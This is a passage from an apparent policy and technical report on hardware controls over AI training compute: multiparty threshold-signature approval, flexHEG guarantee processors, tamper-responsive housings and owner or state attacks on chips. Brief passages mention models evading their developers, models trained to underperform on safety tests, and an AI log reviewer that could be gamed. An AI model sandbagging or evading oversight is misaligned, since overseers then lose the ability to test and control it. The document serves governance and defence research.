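Under multiparty authorisation, chips would start a training run only after receiving signatures from a set number of independent parties. This would divide the power that an expiring licence gives to a single authority, and would tie each permission to a named run. The cryptography is well established, but it is much harder to make chips identify the approved run and to find signers who would refuse only for safety reasons.

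Sastry and colleagues set out the idea in a few paragraphs. Manufacturers would modify AI chips and their software so that they start a workload only when every required party has signed it. This would give the parties digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large uses of computing power, including training runs and risky inference jobs. Sastry and colleagues say only extreme scenarios may justify this. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield adds a use in export policy, since a smuggled chip is worth little to a buyer who can't get the signatures.

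Neither description explains how a chip would detect that it is part of a large workload. If every job needed signatures, the signers would also control whether a hospital could run its AI assistant. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests always allowing any work on small clusters with little outside bandwidth. The signers' approval could then enable fast links between these clusters for a single run. Without approval, a developer could still use low-communication training to connect the clusters over their slow links, so this approach has the same weakness as a fixed set.

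### How several parties sign one message

A chip needs only the signer's public key to check a signature, just as it does to check a licence. Each signature is valid for one exact message, so the check fails if anyone changes a single character.

The simplest way to require approval from several parties is to have each one sign the same message with its own key. A chip stores all their public keys and starts only if every signature is valid. Multisignature schemes can combine the signatures into a single short one, but every party still has to sign.

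A threshold rule, written "k of n", requires approval from only some of the parties, such as three of five. A chip can enforce this rule by storing five public keys and counting the valid signatures. Alternatively, the parties can share one secret key that none of them holds in full. Three points determine a parabola, so the key can be the height at which a certain parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of the five parties can receive a different point on the curve. Any three parties can work out the curve and therefore the key. Two parties learn nothing about the key, because for every possible height there is a parabola through their two points.

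Real schemes use a special arithmetic on whole numbers, but the principle is the same. In a threshold signature scheme, each party uses its own point to compute a partial signature, so the parties never rebuild the key. Any three partial signatures combine into a full signature, which the chip checks against a single public key.

Separate keys leave a record of who approved each run, whereas a standard threshold signature looks the same whichever three parties produced it. A shared key makes it easier to replace a signer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Petrie's off-switches have the public keys wired permanently into the chip, so with five separate keys, changing one signer would mean replacing the chips. The holders of a shared key can give a new group points on a different curve that crosses the axis at the same height, which keeps the public key the same. But any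 three of the old points could still be used to approve a run, so at least three of the five former holders must destroy theirs.

### Following one request

No published proposal specifies a complete approval procedure, so the one below combines parts of several. Suppose a developer wants to train the earlier example's 400-billion-parameter model on 32,768 chips, using 10^26 FLOP over 88 days.

The developer first submits a declaration containing the training program and its settings, the starting weights, the planned amount of computation, and the identities of the chips. The developer also describes the safety tests it will run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a more detailed declaration, in which the operator labels a workload as training or inference and states which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights and the training data.

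The signers' technical staff examine the declaration. They need enough detail to judge the risk, but many of those details are trade secrets. Some signers may therefore see only a summary, or a yes-or-no answer from a program that checks the details in a protected environment.

If the signers agree to the run, they sign a short message. Each item in it prevents a different kind of cheating.

| Item in the signed approval | What a developer could do without it |
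|---|---|
| Hash of the program and settings | Show the signers one program and run another |
| Hash of the starting weights | Continue training a model that has already used 10^26 FLOP |
| Maximum computation | Keep going after 10^26 FLOP |
| List of chips | Use the approval on a second cluster as well |
| Unique run number | Load the same approval again once the allowance is gone |
| Expiry date | Keep the approval and use it years later |

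Each chip checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether its own identity is on the list. Checking the program too would need the combined attestation of the GPU and the server's main processor. The chips also have to check one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an operator could build a cluster that mixes compliant chips with malicious ones that lack the mechanism. Compliant chips could guard against this by requesting a certificate signed by the verifier from every other chip in the cluster.

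To enforce the total, the approval can give each chip an allowance of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The allowances add up to 10^26 FLOP, so no chip needs to track the others' usage. Unlike ordinary licences, these allowances link the counters to a particular run, as long as the chips accept no weights or gradients from outside it.

Hardware failures complicate the list of chips. If each chip fails about once a year, as DeepMind assumed in its simulation, 32,768 chips will have about 90 failures a day. The signers would have to approve spares in advance, or let a technical body replace failed chips and transfer their unused allowance to the replacements.

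If the developer changes the program before the run starts, its hash no longer matches the approval and the chips won't run it. Changes during the run need other checks. The signers could compare the approved amount of computation with the signed meter readings that O'Gara and colleagues describe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that repeating parts of the training, as in Shavit's scheme, can verify nearly every property of a run, including its data. These checks reveal a violation only after it has happened, so the signers also need a way to stop the run.

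Honest developers also change their runs to fix bugs, remove bad data, and adjust settings when training becomes unstable. Leaving 32,768 chips idle while they wait for new signatures would cost about $4.4 million a day at the early-2024 price of $5.60 per chip-hour. The signers could approve a range of settings beforehand, but a wide range also gives a dishonest developer more freedom. The right range depends on how often real runs change, which outsiders know little about.

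### Starting, continuing and stopping

If approval is required only to start a training run, the run cannot begin until the signers approve it, but after that they have no power over it, even if a test in the second month shows that the model is dangerous.

Under continued approval, licences expire and the signers must renew them at regular intervals. If they do not, the run ends when the current licence expires. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a global version of this. Industrial AI hardware would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The signatures would authorise either every device or none. Buterin wants to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years in an emergency.

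Under Buterin's design, the signers can't single out a company or country they dislike, as they could if they approved runs individually. They also can't stop one dangerous run without stopping nearly all industrial AI hardware. Any one of the three bodies could cause that shutdown by failing to sign.

If the signers share a power to stop a run, it continues unless enough of them act to stop it, so a legitimate developer isn't harmed when signers fail to respond. Chips can't enforce this reliably, because their owner can block a stop signal. The signers could set up a server that renews the approval automatically until enough of them tell it to stop, but whoever controlled that server would control the run.

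A cruder way to stop a run on chips in a monitored building is to cut the building's power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this as the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt. If several states had inspectors on site, they could share control of the power supply without any change to the chips.

The rule for starting a run can differ from the rule for continuing it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest this approach for updating the rules that chips enforce. Every approver would have to sign a new version, but a majority could extend the existing one, so that no single approver could force concessions from the others by refusing to extend it. Similarly, a training run with five approvers might need all five signatures to start but only three to continue, so three approvers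 would have to refuse before the run stopped.

### The arithmetic of five signers

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for an attacker to approve a run, but easier for an absent signer to block one. Suppose that each signer's key has a 5 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control, and that each signer is unavailable 10 per cent of the time. (These figures are illustrative arithmetic and come from none of the proposals. The calculation assumes that each signer's failures are independent of the others'.)

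Under a three-of-five rule, an attacker needs at least three keys:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent

In the formula, 10 is the number of ways to choose three of the five signers, and 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The same formula with 0.10 and 0.90 gives the chance that at least three signers are unavailable, which would block a legitimate run. The last column covers an 88-day run that needs 13 approvals because approval is renewed weekly.

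| Signatures required | Chance of an illegitimate approval | Chance of blocking a legitimate approval | Chance of at least one block in 13 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 75% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% | 67% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 99.9% |

Requiring three of five signatures is better than relying on a single signer in every column. Requiring all five makes an illegitimate approval almost impossible, but it makes weekly renewals unworkable unless the signers are far more dependable than assumed here. Sastry and colleagues describe a rule that needs every party's signature, which is the least practical version for a run that needs repeated approval. Sending renewals out for signature several days early could reduce the number that are blocked, because someone absent on Monday could still sign on Thursday.

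### When signers fail together

The very low percentages in the table assume that the signers are independent, which real signers are unlikely to be. Suppose all five keep their keys in the same model of secure device, which has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes every key at once. The chance of an illegitimate approval rises to about 1.1 per cent under the three-of-five rule and 1 per cent under the five-of-five rule. Requiring more signers barely helps, because the shared device is the main risk. Using devices from different manufacturers would help much more.

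Alliances have a similar effect. If three of the five signers are governments that always vote together, a three-of-five rule gives the same protection as a single signer. An attacker who controls the leading government can approve anything, and a dispute within that government can block everything. A four-of-five rule would at least force the alliance to persuade one of the other two signers.

Signers can also depend on the same information. If five regulators all rely on the developer's safety tests and those tests are wrong, they will probably all make the same mistake. Each regulator would need its own technical staff or contractor for five signatures to provide much more protection than one.

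Political pressure is harder to quantify, and it's likely to be strongest when the signers' independence matters most. A government that believes it is losing a race for military AI may order its regulator, auditors and companies to approve a run on the same day. In a trade war, signers who were reliable for years may all stop answering requests from the other side. Signers' behaviour in quiet times is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

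### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent the permissive action link, which prevents any one person from unlocking a nuclear weapon. According to the paper, these locks reduce the risk of error or malice and make it clearer who is responsible. The comparison supports the principle that a state may accept hardware that prevents the people who hold a dangerous machine from using it on their own.

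The nuclear analogy is much weaker as a guide to the decision the signers would face. Everyone involved in a nuclear launch knows roughly what the weapon will do, but the danger of a training run is uncertain beforehand. Scaling laws predict particular skills poorly, so a signer who reads the whole declaration may still not know whether the model will be able to design a weapon or evade its developers. Several people would find it much harder to agree on a forecast of that danger than to confirm a launch order.

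Continued approval deals with part of this problem, because the signers could test the model at each renewal and stop the run if the results were bad. But a developer could train the model to underperform on these tests, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes preventing this as a very difficult open problem.

Nuclear locks also operate inside a single chain of command. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, so the locks restrain the people who handle the weapons but not the president. The state that owns the weapons wants the locks to work, but under an AI agreement rivals would hold keys to each other's computers, and an owner might secretly want the lock to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the related point that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states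 and cannot disable them remotely.

The lock on a weapon also stays useful for as long as the weapon exists, but a signature requirement on a training run no longer matters once the run is complete, because the developer can copy the weights to other chips.

### Optimists, pessimists and rivals

The main argument for shared control is the unilateralist's curse, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described in a 2016 paper cited by Sastry and colleagues. When several actors can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all, so one actor's honest mistake is enough. Suppose five developers could each start the same dangerous run, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them can act alone, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will start it. If three of the five have to agree, the chance of the run starting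 falls to 0.9 per cent.

If all five signers must approve a training run, the most pessimistic one decides. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe and valuable run, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will block it. A majority rule protects against both wrongly rejecting a safe run and wrongly approving a dangerous one, as long as the signers are honest and independent.

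The default can matter more than the number of signers. Aarne and Petrie consider an agreement in which chips may do anything until all the approvers sign a restriction. They conclude that the most risk-tolerant approver then dominates, because it can refuse every new limit. If chips may not run large computations until the same approvers all sign a permission, the most cautious approver dominates.

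The main objection is that signers may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Sastry and colleagues warn that the scheme could give every party with a veto enormous power. They also note that well-meant efforts to give many groups a veto have blocked good projects, including some that served the goals behind the veto. A state that is behind in AI could reject its rival's runs until it caught up, or offer its signature in exchange for trade concessions. Aarne and Petrie raise the worse possibility that one state secretly bypasses the mechanism on its own chips and then refuses to approve runs on everyone else's.

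Aarne and Petrie point out that if a k-of-n rule replaces the veto, the other states could collude against a state without enough votes to block a decision. Those states could slow down a type of chip that mainly the outvoted state uses, or force it to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, whichever rule works best mathematically. Aarne and Petrie add that requiring every major party's consent may be reasonable if AI development could affect everyone's survival. They think this would work better if research chips were separate from those used for everyday services, so that a deadlock wouldn't switch off the services.

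A majority rule seems the better choice among signers in one country, where courts can review a refusal. Hostile states would probably agree only if each had a veto, and the signers would then need to publish reasons and meet deadlines to discourage selfish refusals. Neither measure would prove bad faith, since a state that wants to delay a competitor can always claim to be worried about safety.

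### Who would sign, and what they would know

For a domestic scheme, Sastry and colleagues suggest dividing the power to approve a training run among government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They say the signers should have an incentive to assess the risk accurately. An auditor whose income depends on the developer has an incentive to approve. A regulator who gets blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful models has an incentive to refuse. Competing developers have the expertise but would gain from every refusal.

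*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes several ways for states to share approval power. If any one government in a group can give the required signature, no single government can shut down another country's chips, but the most permissive one can approve everything. If all or a majority have to sign, approval is harder to get and a group of governments can withhold it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council to govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as its first members, because a small group can change the rules quickly. With two members, neither could be outvoted, so each would have a veto in practice. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and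 10^24 FLOP. A technical body would coordinate these restrictions.

The lower threshold would also generate many requests. At the effective rate used earlier, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days for about $39,000. Universities and small companies could easily afford such runs, so there would be too many for senior officials from five governments to study each one. They would have to delegate routine approvals to the technical body, which would then hold most of the power. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would leave few enough runs for the signers to examine individually, but smaller runs wouldn't need approval.

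Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that four would have an authority approve training before it starts. This doesn't require a special chip, because a government can issue a permit and send inspectors. Chips that check several signatures are a much more demanding version of the same idea.

Sastry and colleagues say that signers must know the relevant features of a run to make an informed decision, but that some details could be commercially or personally sensitive. Each additional signer increases the risk of a leak. If each of five signers has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the details, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one does. Requiring only three of the five to approve doesn't reduce this risk if all five receive the same information.

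Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs for some claims about a planned run. These proofs suit precise claims, such as that the run will use less than 10^26 FLOP, but not the question of whether a model will be dangerous, because nobody can yet state that as a precise property of the program and data. To judge that, some signers or their experts would have to see the details. As a compromise, a small technical team with members from each side could have full access and report only its conclusions to the governments, although the governments' signatures would then all depend on the same team.

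### Why nobody has built it

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates multiparty control "speculative" and reports that no prototype exists. Of the four open questions the survey lists, only how to manage the keys is mainly a matter of cryptography. The others are what to do when a signer doesn't respond, how to choose the signers, and how much delay the approvals would add.

The rating is low because the approval requirement has to hold even against the cluster's owner. A programmer could write software in an afternoon that waits for three signatures, but the owner could remove it. Enforcing approval against the owner's wishes requires chips that can identify the approved program, check neighbouring chips, reliably count their own work, and resist tampering. Current attestation systems include parts of this, but nobody has combined them for a run that uses tens of thousands of chips.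 Manufacturers also have little reason to build such chips until governments decide whose keys to put in them.

A trial of the simple software version could still answer some of the survey's questions. A cooperative developer could require three of five outside signatures for every large job on one of its clusters and record how long the signers take, how often engineers need to change an approved run, and how many requests the signers reject. The trial would cost little and would replace the guesses about delays with measurements before anyone designed a chip based on those guesses. It wouldn't show whether the mechanism could withstand a hostile owner or whether rival states would sign honestly.

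## Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures

A licence or a set of signatures can cap a training run only if the hardware can determine which computation belongs to that run. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most complete proposal for doing this. It would give each AI chip a second processor that tracks the computation behind every piece of data, and seal both in a housing that disables the chip if someone opens it. In theory, this solves the counting problem that simple meters cannot solve, provided that hidden results cannot enter as ordinary data and the housing is strong enough to keep the owner out.

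David Dalrymple, then at ARIA, a British government research funder, conceived the idea. *Memo* (2024) set out two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Dalrymple originally envisioned chips that would enforce the rules entirely by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was.

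*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple wrote with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann, drops that aim for early versions. Nobody could justify trusting hardware so much when it had never been widely used, so inspectors would have to examine some devices and would need a register of owners and locations to find them.

### The processor and the housing

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer on the path between the AI chip and everything else. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of the same series, call this arrangement an interlock. All data and instructions for the chip pass through the processor, so it can record them, encrypt outgoing data, and block what the rules forbid. It needs little information about the AI chip's internal workings.

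A separate processor also reduces the dependence on Nvidia that limits today's attestation. It can be simple enough for outsiders to check, and its designers can publish its full design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on any answer that at least two of them give.

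The housing contains a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If they detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip. It could discharge capacitors into the chip, permanently set thousands of tiny switches throughout its circuits, or ignite a reactive material called nanothermite.

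A simpler, tamper-evident housing would only leave a trace of the intrusion. That is enough to support claims about past use, as long as inspectors visit. To enforce a cap on an owner willing to break it openly, the housing has to disable the chip when someone breaks in. This leaves open how well any housing would resist a state. Any housing also has to let out a lot of heat, since Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne suggest a sealed loop of coolant with a heat exchanger at the wall, or a metal foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for tools.

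### Following one capped run

Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a developer starts the earlier 88-day run on 32,768 chips. Each chip first switches off and on again to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor then creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.

The developer declares which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor gets the public keys of its chip's intended recipients, either from a stored table or by asking a governing body to approve the cluster. It creates an encryption key for its outgoing data and sends that key in encrypted form only to those recipients. A chip without a genuine guarantee processor can't obtain the key, so it can't read the traffic.

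Each processor keeps a log of every session that has contributed to its data, recording the session number and the FLOP performed in that session. The processor attaches this log to everything its chip sends. The receiving processor adds any sessions missing from its own log and keeps the higher FLOP count for sessions already listed.

Petrie and Aarne use an example to show why the lines have to stay separate. Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate lines, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The same method works when a developer merges two copies of one earlier model, because both logs contain the same lines for the shared training.

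In the 88-day run, each chip's line grows to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. When the lines add up to 10^26 FLOP, the processors block any further operation on that model. They also block any merger that would exceed the cap.

This is how flexHEG deals with the aggregation problem. A hundred unrelated runs of 10^25 FLOP each have their own log, and none comes near the cap. If the developer merges the results of those runs, the logs merge too. The developer can also answer chatbot requests all year without affecting the count in any of these logs.

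Low-communication training doesn't avoid the count, because every exchange includes the log, however infrequent the exchanges are. If the groups in this run exchanged updates every 100 steps, they would perform only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP between exchanges, or 0.004 per cent of the cap.

According to Petrie and Aarne, the log takes up about 30 MB for a million chips, so it would take up about 1 MB for this run. That is negligible compared with a gradient exchange of several gigabytes. But chips that divide a layer between them send much smaller messages. In the earlier example, the activations for 1,000 tokens take up 33 MB, so attaching the 30 MB log for a million chips would nearly double the traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some processors could summarise the counts for whole groups of chips.

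The processor also needs a reliable count of the work done by its own chip. It could read the chip's performance counters, examine the instructions, or estimate the work from power use. More cautiously, it could count the chip as running at peak speed whenever it was on. The owner could not then understate the total, but if the chip ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, the count would be 2.5 times the true figure.

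### What belongs to a run

The log includes all the work that could have contributed to a result. Like the European Commission's rules, it counts synthetic examples that the developer throws away. But it also counts safety tests run in the same session, which the Commission leaves out.

The difference matters most when one model's output trains another. The second model inherits the first one's whole log, so a developer could not use text from a model at the cap to train even a small new model. States could write an exception for this, but that would give developers a reason to disguise forbidden work as exempt.

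Data from outside the system has no log. A developer could train a model up to the cap, save the weights, and load them into a new session as if they were training data. Encryption prevents much of this if weights can only leave the chips with the log attached and in a form that only other flexHEG chips can read. Encryption doesn't help with weights from chips that have no guarantee processor.

Petrie and Aarne would therefore record a hash of all incoming data and require one of two safeguards. Either an auditor could inspect samples and confirm that people had written the data, or the processor could accept only data whose hash somebody had published, say, three months earlier. A developer who wanted to chain ten runs of 10^26 FLOP would then have to wait more than two years in total between runs. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without either safeguard, as long as the processors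 kept a running total.

The run in the example uses about 42 trillion tokens, or 170 TB at four bytes each, and the model's weights take up 0.8 TB. Disguised weights would therefore make up about half a per cent of the data, and an auditor who checked 600 random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that contained them. The auditor would still have to recognise the weights, which might be hard if the developer had encoded them as plausible text.

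The delay has problems too. Three months is tolerable for old web pages but not for user conversations or search results that a model needs during training. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of seconds might be enough to stop developers from secretly linking simultaneous runs. That looks too short if the developers use low-communication training. The groups that trained Covenant-72B worked for 20 minutes between exchanges, so waiting a few more seconds would have barely slowed them.

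### Changing the rules by signed update

Suppose a group of states wants to lower the cap to 10^25 FLOP. They publish the new firmware, each state examines it, and the guarantee processors accept it once enough states have signed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for bigger changes. A simple majority might be enough to move the cap within an agreed range, while rewriting the whole system would need a supermajority. An update could also change who is allowed to sign the next one.

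Owners have little reason to install a stricter rule. The states could force them to do so by issuing operating licences that name the oldest permitted firmware version. If licences lasted three months, an owner could still ignore the new cap long enough for the 32,768 chips to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. A data centre with no internet connection could receive shorter, more frequent licences through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

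Some protection for owners could be permanent, such as the exemption for small clusters with slow outside links. But the states could not fix a flaw in a permanent rule without the owners' cooperation, so they would have to choose the size of the permitted clusters carefully and leave a margin for better training methods.

Secret exemptions are harder to rule out. A signature proves that a state approved an update, but a state can't easily prove that it hasn't signed a different update for its own chips. Petrie and Aarne think proving this would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

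### Rules about content

A cap in FLOP suits this system because the processor only has to add and compare numbers. A ban on training with dangerous biological data is harder to enforce because someone has to judge which data is dangerous. An auditor could approve files beforehand, and the processors could then accept only data whose hashes match the approved files, which would confirm that nobody had changed them.

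That method fails when the danger depends on what the user intends to do with the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of searching a computer system for security flaws, which requires the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running inside the data centre could review the logs for disguised workloads without sending secrets out. But a developer who can test the reviewer can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes. Keeping the reviewer secret would make this harder, though some agreements would depend on all parties being able to inspect it. If the reviewer wrongly blocked an honest developer's work, the developer might have to choose between stopping and revealing the details. Better reviewers could re-examine old logs later. This might deter someone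 who fears exposure, but it would come too late to stop the run.

### False alarms and repairs

A housing designed to destroy chips will sometimes do so because of a false alarm. Suppose that each sealed chip costs $30,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each year. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from any of the proposals.) The owner of 32,768 chips would lose about 33 a year, worth about $1 million. A company whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars would find that annoying but affordable.

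Simultaneous false alarms would be much worse. A cooling failure could heat thousands of housings at once, and a badly calibrated batch of sensors could fail in the same week. *Memo* suggests that losing power should trigger self-destruction, so that nobody can defeat the sensors by draining the battery, but then a flat battery in a warehouse could destroy a working chip.

An enemy could also try to set off alarms deliberately. The flexHEG proposal keeps the alarm system separate from the guarantee processor so that no remote command can trigger it. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) says that the rate of false alarms will depend on how engineers calibrate the sensors, and recommends testing this thoroughly before anyone deploys the device.

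Erasing the keys without destroying the chip would make mistakes less damaging, because an inspector could examine the device and restore it. But it would leave a thief with an intact chip. The chip could depend on the erased keys to decrypt its firmware, but Petrie and Aarne point out that one leaked copy of the firmware might then unlock every stolen device.

Small housings also make repairs easier. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, with hardware causing most of the unexpected ones. If every chip has its own housing, technicians can replace a faulty chip as they do now. A sealed rack is easier to design, but technicians can't open it without breaking the seal. If 5 per cent of chips failed permanently each year, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about 13 in four years, so the owner would have to buy spares at the start.

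### Slower traffic

The guarantee processor has to encrypt and inspect data as fast as the chip sends it. Petrie and Aarne's rough estimates for an H100 vary greatly depending on where the processor is placed.

| Traffic that the processor encrypts | Data rate | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the server and outside network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| Fast links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 3% |
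| Connection to the chip's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

A loss of 3 per cent would add less than three days to the 88-day run. The encryption hardware on Nvidia's newer links should reduce the overhead.

Waiting could be a bigger problem. Once a processor has sent its log, new data must not influence a result that is still being sent, or the logged count would be too low. The processor can hold back incoming data until the message has gone. Chips that share a layer exchange data many times in every step, so even short waits would add up. To account for the sending chip's own work, Petrie and Aarne suggest adding a margin to the count in advance, so that the chip does not have to stop to update the log.

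If full encryption adds too much overhead, the processors could authenticate a random selection of data blocks that an attacker can't predict. This adds far less overhead, but it leaves the data readable and gives an attacker some chance of altering a block undetected.

### Five ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare changes to software, firmware and hardware, and consider the network card the most promising part for an outside team to modify. In their estimates for firmware and retrofitted parts, they assume that integration with existing machines goes smoothly.

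| Option | Security | Delay | Work and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's main processor | Can prove what ran but can't block other software; weak against an owner with physical access | Shortest; no figure | Little or no new hardware |
| New firmware for existing chips | Harder to replace than software, but physical attacks can defeat the start-up check | 2–4 years | The maker of each component has to sign the firmware |
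| Retrofitted processor and housing | Better physical protection, but easier to separate from the chip than built-in parts | 2–4 years | 2–10 person-years to develop a tamper-evident housing |
| Network card as interlock | Controls traffic between servers but not the fast links inside them | 2–4 years | Cloud companies would have to replace or adapt their own cards |
| New silicon | Best protection and access to data | 3.7–7.9 years | Needs the chipmaker's help; can't protect existing chips |

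They do not estimate a price per chip for any option. They guess that buyers would accept an extra 1 to 2 per cent on the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with strong support from the top.

For new silicon, changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful at the frontier for about three or four years after that. If a chipmaker started in October 2026, older chips would stop being useful at the frontier between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade. Only the quicker, less secure options could come close to meeting that date.

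A network card can be a useful compromise because companies already replace it separately from the AI chip. But in a rack of 72 GPUs, most traffic stays on fast links that the card can't observe. The card could read the chips' memory directly, but a skilled attacker might feed it false readings. Alternatively, it could treat the whole rack as one machine and attribute all of the rack's computation to any data that leaves it.

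Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. The individual projects would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining them into one system. Even $100 million is only about a fifth of the $520 million that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost at early-2024 cloud prices. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than time and the cooperation of chipmakers.

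The flexHEG team expects early versions to compromise on both security and the rules they can support. It says that strong physical protection and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop. The first systems might use locks, seals, cameras and existing attestation, with a network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server.

### Prototypes and commercial parts

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor, and would not meet all the security requirements. *Memo* aimed for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a prototype that took detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Such measurements can help to recognise a workload, but the prototype doesn't test the shared log or a housing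 that disables the chip.

ARIA commissioned the 2025 reports, and the idea has since reached wider policy debates. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes flexHEG as one layer of protection for AI models that anyone can download. He makes a policy argument and offers no new engineering evidence.

More of the hardware now exists because customers want it for other reasons. In 2025 the flexHEG team was still waiting for confidential computing across several GPUs, and Nvidia now offers it for a whole rack. Companies that want to protect their weights from theft also have a reason to buy better housings. They have much less reason to pay for a log that can stop their own training run or a housing that destroys their chips, so governments would probably have to fund or require those parts.

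## Tampering, stolen keys and forged attestations

A compute cap built into chips has to withstand an owner who has years to try to break it and may be a government. A well-equipped state can probably break into any single chip. The cap can still work if the state has to repeat that effort for every chip and inspectors can find signs of tampering, but not if a single flaw lets the state break into all the chips at once.

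### When the owner is the attacker

The owner of an AI chip can spend a long time tampering with it and doesn't have to hide the work. The hackers and dishonest technicians who worry a customer renting a server have little time at the machine and have to avoid notice. A company with 32,768 chips could ruin a hundred of them while learning to break the rest, which would cost about $3 million at $30,000 per chip.

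O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on physical protection deals with smart cards and small controllers, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Attackers' tools are also getting cheaper, including electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them. Smaller and more complex circuits make it harder for an attacker to find a particular security feature, but also for an inspector to find a hidden backdoor.

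An attacker's fear of discovery matters as much as its budget. O'Gara and colleagues borrow three settings from CNAS. In the minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. Covert and open adversaries both spend heavily, but only covert ones care about being discovered. A state could be a covert adversary while it wants to stay in an agreement and become an open one when it decides to leave.

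### Companies, private groups and states

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides attackers into commercial companies, well-funded private groups and states.

A company that wants to avoid fees or reporting would mostly attack the software. It might replace firmware that the chip doesn't check properly, exploit a mistake in the licence check, or disguise a training run as other work. Signed firmware and a sound root of trust can plausibly stop the first two attacks, and the H100 already has versions of both. These features don't protect the chip against physical attack, but Petrie and Aarne think such limited protection may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it.

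A private group in a country that tolerates its activities can also mount physical attacks with equipment anyone can buy. It could infer secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions, or disturb the power supply so that a security check gives the wrong answer. Designers have defences against both, but these take up space, and according to the survey, Petrie's off-switch blocks probably don't have room for them at about 40,000 transistors each. Space alone is a weak objection, since 10,000 blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5 per cent of an H100. The defences' need for power and design effort, which the survey also raises, is a stronger objection because Petrie's figures don't come from a working chip. A sealed housing should resist these groups better, since designers can concentrate the defences in one strong barrier.

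States have laboratories that can open chips and read and alter their circuits. Petrie and Aarne think that such attackers can probably defeat even the best current housings. The survey argues, however, that altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. Its argument depends on the cost per chip, which Petrie and Aarne say is difficult to estimate.

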